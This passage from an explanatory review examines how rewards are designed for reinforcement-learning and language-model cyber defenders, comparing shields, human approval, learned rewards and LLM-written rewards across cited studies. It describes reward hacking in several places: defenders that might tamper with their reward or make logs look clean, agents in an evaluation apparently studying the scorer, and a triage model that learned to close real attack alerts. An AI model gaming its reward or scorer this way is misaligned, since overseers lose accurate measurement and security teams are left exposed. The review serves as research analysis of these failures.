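- At least three hosts must stay active, meaning that the defender has not isolated them and the attacker has not destroyed them.

The program works out which actions are safe by working backwards from the states that break the rule. These form the initial unsafe set. The program then adds any state where the attacker has a move into the set, and any state where all of the defender's moves lead there, and repeats this until there are none left to add. Of the 150,000 states in the model, 100,000 broke the rule from the start and another 26,270 allowed the attacker to force a violation. The shield keeps the defender within the remaining 23,730.

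Hsain and Almuhammadi then trained a defender and an attacker against each other inside the shield. They repeated the analysis with four changes to the network or the rules, using ten training runs for each. A safe defence existed in all five versions and the defender never broke the rule, but the average share of clean hosts differed greatly between versions.

| Version | Clean hosts |
|---|---|
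| Original network, attacker can try to destroy hosts at most twice | 53.9% |
| Many more links between hosts | 22.7% |
| No limit on attempts to destroy hosts | 47.5% |
| Only two hosts have to stay active | 77.9% |
| Forgotten VPN link removed | 80.7% |

The low figures are possible because the rule barely covers ordinary intrusions. A compromised host still counts as active, so an attacker could hold four of the five hosts without breaking the rule, as long as the backup server was safe. The shield enforces only what its designers specified, and everything else depends on the reward, the attacker and the network layout.

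The guarantee also holds only within the model, where the outcome of every action is certain and the shield sees the true state of every host. A real shield would have to rely on alerts, so it might allow a dangerous action because it missed an intrusion, or block a necessary one because of a false alarm. The number of states is also an obstacle, since each additional host multiplies it by five.

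### Asking a person first

A security team could let a defender scan hosts freely but require a person's approval before it restores or isolates one. This would help when the reward penalizes disruption too lightly. KEEP makes 77 restores per episode in CAGE 4, and a reviewer who always knew which hosts were compromised would reject the roughly 42 aimed at clean hosts. But requests would arrive every six or seven steps, and the attacker could keep moving while the defender waited for an answer.

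There is little evidence on how well human approval works with learned defenders. Silva tested a check called AskHuman, which is meant to refer doubtful actions to a person. Over 30 episodes, its results were identical to those of a version without a separate approval check. The confidence threshold was zero, so low confidence could never trigger a referral. Human operators in the Swedish trial outperformed the automated defenders, but they ran the defence themselves rather than reviewing an agent's requests.

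Approval, masks and shields are best at containing reward errors that cause too much disruption. In the three-host example, a rule that two hosts must stay reachable would stop the defender from isolating all three, but the original proxy would still give the defender no reason to reconnect the third. A mask can also remove a defender's access to sensors and detection rules so that it cannot use them to tamper with its reward.

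Errors that cause too little action are harder to contain. If the reward does not account for a quiet intruder, the defender may never propose a response, and a reviewer would then have nothing to approve. A shield would help only if its rule covered that intruder and its sensors could detect it.

### Stating the costs openly

Hammar and Stadler's model of intrusion response keeps a single reward but makes its trade-off easy to inspect. It treats defence as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the main decision is when to act. In the first version, *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the defender watches intrusion alerts and login attempts and can block the network's public gateway once, which cuts off both the attacker and legitimate clients. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) allows several stops, each of which interrupts the service.

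*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) defines the reward for each step using three values: R_sla for maintaining the service, R_int for the loss from an intrusion (a negative number), and R_st for stopping one. L is the number of stops available.

| Defender's choice | No intrusion | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | R_sla | R_sla + R_int / L |
| Stop | 0 | R_st / L |

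Suppose the defender can stop only once, by blocking the gateway. It earns 1 point for each step the service runs, loses 5 points for each step an intrusion continues, and earns 10 points for stopping an intrusion. An intruder arrives after 20 quiet steps. If the defender stops as soon as the intruder arrives, it earns 20 + 10 = 30. If it waits another ten steps, it earns 20 + 10 × (1 − 5) + 10 = −10. If it blocks the gateway at the start, it earns 0, so shutting everything down in advance is no longer the best policy, although it was under the three-host proxy.

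The owners can question each of these values directly. For example, a manager can judge whether one step of intrusion does as much harm as losing five steps of service, as the values here imply. The values still matter, because if the service were worth 6 points per step, the defender would earn 1 point for every step it left the intruder alone, and might never intervene. The 2025 work rules this out by assuming that an intrusion does more harm than the service is worth.

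The model is easy to read partly because it leaves so much out. It has one value for the whole service and one for any intrusion, so a stolen customer database counts the same as an infected laptop. Adding those distinctions would bring the reward closer to what the owners want, but they would have to supply many more values.

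## Can people or language models supply a better reward?

Even in Hammar and Stadler's simple model, someone has to decide how much a step of working service is worth compared with a step of intrusion. Analysts make such judgements every day without putting numbers on them, and some researchers try to infer the reward from what analysts do. Others use a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write the reward. A language model can also act as the defender, relying partly on security knowledge from its training.

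### Inferring the reward from behaviour

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. Researchers record how experts handle a series of incidents, then search for a reward under which those actions would have earned a high return. The human operators in the Swedish trial would be natural experts to record, since they beat every automated defence.

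More than one reward usually fits the observed behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every policy then earns the same return. Potential-based shaping, which adds points without changing the best policy, turns any reward that fits into infinitely many others that fit equally well. Even if researchers fix the form of the reward, behaviour may only narrow its numbers to a range. In the three-host example, restoring on alert was the best of the three policies for any downtime penalty between about 0.18 and 7.5. Watching an analyst who always restores on alert would show only that their penalty lies in that range, whose upper end is about 40 times its lower end.

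People also act under pressure. The recorded actions of an analyst who left a server infected overnight would look the same whether the analyst thought downtime was very harmful or was busy with another incident.

### Asking analysts to compare responses

It's often easier to say which of two responses is better than to demonstrate a good one. Developers of language models already use such judgements. As *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, they train a reward model on pairs of responses that people have ranked, then train the language model to score well on it. The usual formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

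P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

where R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts R until the predicted probabilities match people's choices. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 points to every response changes nothing.

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) gives an example in which ransomware has infected a server. Its response disconnects the server, makes an exact copy of the disk, then wipes and rebuilds the server. Suppose analysts compare this response, A, with a faster one, B, that skips the copy. A preserves the evidence but takes the server offline for six hours, while B destroys the evidence and takes it offline for two. If the analysts choose A 80% of the time, the formula implies that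 A's reward is about 1.39 points higher than B's.

Suppose the reward gives e points for preserving evidence and subtracts d points for each hour offline. From the choices, we can work out only that e − 4d = 1.39. The table shows three rewards that satisfy this equation, and what each implies for a larger disk that takes longer to copy.

| Points for evidence | Penalty per hour offline | A preferred if copying adds 4 hours | A preferred if copying adds 10 hours |
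|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1.79 | 0.1 | 80% | 69% |
| 5.39 | 1 | 80% | 1% |

The choice of comparisons matters as much as their number, because asking about the larger disk would distinguish between these rewards, while repeating the original question a thousand times would not.

Some parts of an incident response are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues divide recovery into six goals: containing the attack, establishing its scope, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system and restoring service. An analyst can check that a disk copy exists and that the server works again. But Gao and colleagues point out that logs and alerts leave the defender unsure whether it has found the whole attack or removed the attacker. Logs may be quiet because the intruder has left or because the intruder is waiting.

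A reward learned from such comparisons could therefore favour responses that make the logs look clean. In a simulator, researchers could avoid this by showing analysts the true state of the network before they choose. On a live network, researchers would have to wait for a later investigation, which might never find the intruder.

The learned reward is also a proxy. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* warns that a model can exploit accidental patterns in the reward model and score highly while going against people's real preferences. For example, if the responses analysts preferred usually included a disk copy, a defender might learn to copy disks even when the copy is useless.

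### Treating the written reward as evidence

A written reward is evidence of what its designer wants, even if the formula is wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes inferring the true reward from the written one and the environment for which the designer wrote it. The main assumption, stated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is that an agent trained on the written reward does approximately what the designer wants in the training environment. A candidate for the true reward is therefore more plausible if that agent's behaviour would score well under it. If plausible candidates assign different rewards to a new situation, the true reward there is uncertain, and an agent using this method can plan to avoid the situation.

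Suppose a designer trains a defender on a network of office workstations and deducts 1 point for restoring any host. The live network also contains a factory controller. The true penalty for restoring it could be 1, 10 or 100 points, and training could not reveal which, because the training network had no controller. An ordinary defender would apply the 1-point penalty and restore the controller as readily as a workstation. A defender using inverse reward design would treat the penalty as unknown and avoid restoring the controller.

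Holding back works for a robot that can take another route, but a network defender may have no safe alternative. If an intruder is already on the controller, leaving the controller alone could be the worst choice, and the written reward doesn't reliably measure that harm either. Asking a person would make more sense.

The method also can't repair a reward that fails during training. In the three-host example, the proxy reward taught the defender to isolate every host. If the designer left that reward in place, the method would treat the isolation as evidence that the owners don't mind downtime, so someone still has to check what the trained defender does.

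### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions from a plain-language description. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 15-host network in the Cyberwheel simulator. The defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The attacker followed a script that ended in an "impact", such as encrypting a system or stealing data.

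Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the simulator and a reward table written by human experts, and asked how to make the defender more proactive. The model's first table rewarded the defender for placing decoys. The researchers then asked for a version in which decoys still carried a penalty. Points marked "recurring" apply again at every later step.

| Defender's action | Expert table | Proactive 1 | Proactive 2 |
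|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, recurring −1 | −5, recurring −1 |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20, recurring +2 | −5, recurring −0.5 |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, recurring −2 | −10 |

The model also wrote "aggressive" and "stealthy" tables for the attacker, which set how many points the defender loses when an attack succeeds. For an impact, the defender loses 50 points under the expert table. It loses 150 immediately and a recurring 50 under the aggressive table, and 15 immediately and the same recurring 50 under the stealthy one. The attacker's script stayed the same, so these personas changed only the defender's reward.

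A designer could see from these numbers, before any training, that the language model had turned "proactive" into rewards for activity, whether or not the activity helps. Under the paper's formula, a defender that did nothing for 100 steps on a network with no attacker would lose about 5,550 points with either proactive table. Under Proactive 1, placing three decoys immediately earns 60 points, which more than offsets the expert table's 50-point penalty for an impact.

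Mukherjee and colleagues trained a defender with PPO for each of the nine combinations and tested each one over 50 episodes of 100 steps. They measured how often the defender took each action and how many steps the attacker needed to cause its first impact. In 95% of episodes, the attacker needed more steps than the number shown in the table, so higher is better.

| Attacker's table | Expert defender | Proactive 1 | Proactive 2 |
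|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The time to first impact is a fairer test than the return because it doesn't depend on any reward in the experiment. By this measure, the second proactive reward table did better than the expert table in two of three cases and worse in the other. With the expert attacker table, the first proactive defender placed many more decoys than the expert-trained defender, but the attacker caused an impact sooner against it.

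Each figure depends on the two or three worst episodes out of 50, so differences of a few steps are weak evidence. All nine defenders faced the same attacker, so the results don't support Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that a defender should switch personas to suit the attacker. If the differences are real, they show only that the defender that held out for 18 steps was the best of the nine.

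The measure also covers only one harm, leaving out later impacts, the number of compromised hosts and the work of maintaining decoys. The experiment cannot show that a language model writes better rewards than experts do, because the model started from the experts' table and received extra instructions.

In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a much smaller role. They trained defenders with PPO in CAGE 2 and its predecessor, CAGE 1. At regular intervals, a program described recent intrusions that were spreading and asked the model what to do on each host. A defender earned a bonus of up to 0.01 points when its choice matched the advice. The model never chose an action, and the trained defender runs without it. The table gives the average score after 300,000 training steps. Scores closer to zero are better.

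| Benchmark and attacker | PPO | Best potential-based shaping | Language-model bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

The bonuses can add at most 1 point to a 100-step episode, so they barely change what the reward favours. They seem to help training find good actions sooner. In CAGE 2 against the B-line attacker, the defenders with the bonus reached −61.3 after 100,000 training steps, compared with −89.7 for PPO alone. But Martinez and colleagues scored every defender with the benchmark's own reward, so their results show faster learning of that reward, including any flaws in it.

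### What a language model may already know

A small neural network with random starting parameters contains no information about forensic evidence, customers or payroll. A language model has learned from text that discusses all of them, so it may avoid harms that the reward doesn't penalise. For example, it might copy a disk before wiping it because incident-response guides recommend this. In the system by Gao and colleagues, some of this knowledge also came from 50,000 worked examples, used for supervised training (learning to reproduce given answers) rather than reinforcement learning.

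A language model's general knowledge can be enough to make it a useful defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), language-model attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on test networks without an active defence. Adding language-model defenders cut this to 0–55%, though they worked from a written prompt and had no training for the task. But attacker success doesn't measure whether legitimate users could keep working.

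In CAGE 4, teams of language models have done much worse than teams trained by reinforcement learning. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) cites results by Castro and colleagues in which the language models averaged −2,547 and the trained teams −493. Some of the gap may come from penalties for restore orders that the simulator discarded, but there is little reason in these scores to think that a language model's general knowledge is enough for the task.

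Reinforcement learning could combine that knowledge with practice, but few researchers have tried it. Shaikh and colleagues cite a survey in which only eight of more than 160 papers on security agents used reinforcement learning or learning from preferences.

### Why a checkable score is still a proxy

The most common approach is to train the model on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Minerva* (2026) does this for questions about cyber threats, using a program that extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a reference answer. This method needs no human rankings or learned reward model, but the program can only check what the reference answer covers.

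Programming tasks have the same weakness. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) notes that if a set of tests accepts a faulty repair, training rewards the model for the fault. Adding tests helps only if the new tests reject faulty repairs. In that audit, a language model judged whether they did. The researchers could check 61 of its approvals by running the code, and 30 of those were wrong.

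METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. The evaluation tested offensive skills, and the agents were not trained network defenders.

Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026), in *I2C-GRPO*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to decide what to investigate next, a part of security work that has no answer to check against. The model examined alerts about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. Several larger language models proposed steps for each investigation, and others ranked the facts worth finding. The trained model earned points for asking about those facts, with most of the weight on the highest-ranked ones. With five facts, the weights are 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, so a question about the top fact alone earns 25/55, or 45% of the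 maximum.

The program scores each question without running it, so a question can earn full marks and turn up nothing, which is why Zloof and colleagues call the reward a proxy. They then tested the whole system on separate traffic with known attacks, independent of the checklists. The system wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless cases, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini. This is good evidence that a reward written by language models can be useful, although only for one kind of attack. The drop in false alarms also appeared only with the most top-heavy weights they tried, so the designer's choice of weights still mattered.

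### A model that learned to close too many alerts

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained another 4-billion-parameter model to sort security alerts from a simulated company. Closing false alarms saves analysts time, but closing an alert about a real attack hides the attack from them. The model received the following reward for each verdict, plus some points for citing the right evidence.

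| Verdict | Alert is an attack | Alert is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | −1 | +1 |
| Send it to an analyst | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call it malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

If the probability of an attack is p, closing an alert earns an average of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5p, so closing is better when p is below 0.4. Few security teams would want to close an alert with a 39% chance of being a real attack. By the same calculation, sending it to an analyst is the best choice only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5.

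Canale first trained the model on correct answers, then used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same alert. The table shows the share of alerts each version closed. The unseen attacks are types that Canale left out of training.

| Training | Familiar attacks closed | Unseen attacks closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
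| Correct answers, one pass | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| The same, then GRPO (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |
| Correct answers, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |

Canale hypothesises that the model learned the incentive to close doubtful alerts. The model's estimate of p is unknown because its stated confidence was 90% for every answer.

A rough count suggests that the reward does not fully explain these closures and that poor training or poor generalisation is at least part of the cause. In the run with the most closures, the model closed about 39 more familiar attacks than before and about 15 more false alarms. Closing an attack scored at least 1.5 points less than the other verdicts, while closing a false alarm scored at most 1.5 points more. The model's score on these test alerts therefore fell, unless its other answers improved a great deal. In a separate run that included every attack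 type in training, GRPO reduced the share of attacks closed from 27% to 16%.

Canale also raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5, which lowers the break-even probability to about 15%. In one pair of runs, the share of unseen attacks closed fell from 57% to 43%. In the other, it rose from 68% to 70%. Part of the reason is that GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers:

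adjusted score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If seven of eight answers send an attack to an analyst and one closes it, the answer that closes it gets an adjusted score of −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5. The larger penalty changes the adjusted scores only in groups with at least three different rewards. The training algorithm may therefore remove most of a designer's correction to a penalty.

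### High rewards with frequent mistakes

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) built a simulator in which language models investigate an intrusion and can isolate hosts, block web domains or reset user accounts. The reward gives 1 point for each correct containment action and deducts 0.5 for each wrong one, up to a limit. It also gives points for identifying the attack correctly, but has no penalty for failing to contain it. Barnes tested four existing models on 40 incidents each. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

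| Model | Average reward | Incidents where it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Wrong action, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest reward and the fewest incidents with a wrong action. It had fewer such incidents in large part because it acted less often. When it did act, it made mistakes about as often as DeepSeek 3.2, so the reward does not simply rank the models backwards. But GPT-5.2 had the second-highest reward and took at least one wrong action in more than four-fifths of incidents. Barnes warns against using total reward alone to decide whether to deploy a model.

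Barnes also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this reward. It acted in 75% of incidents, took a wrong action in 70%, and submitted a final report in only 25%. Barnes concludes that reinforcement learning on this reward alone is not enough, and suggests first training the model on examples of successful responses. Without results for the same model before training, we can't tell how much of this behaviour came from the reward.
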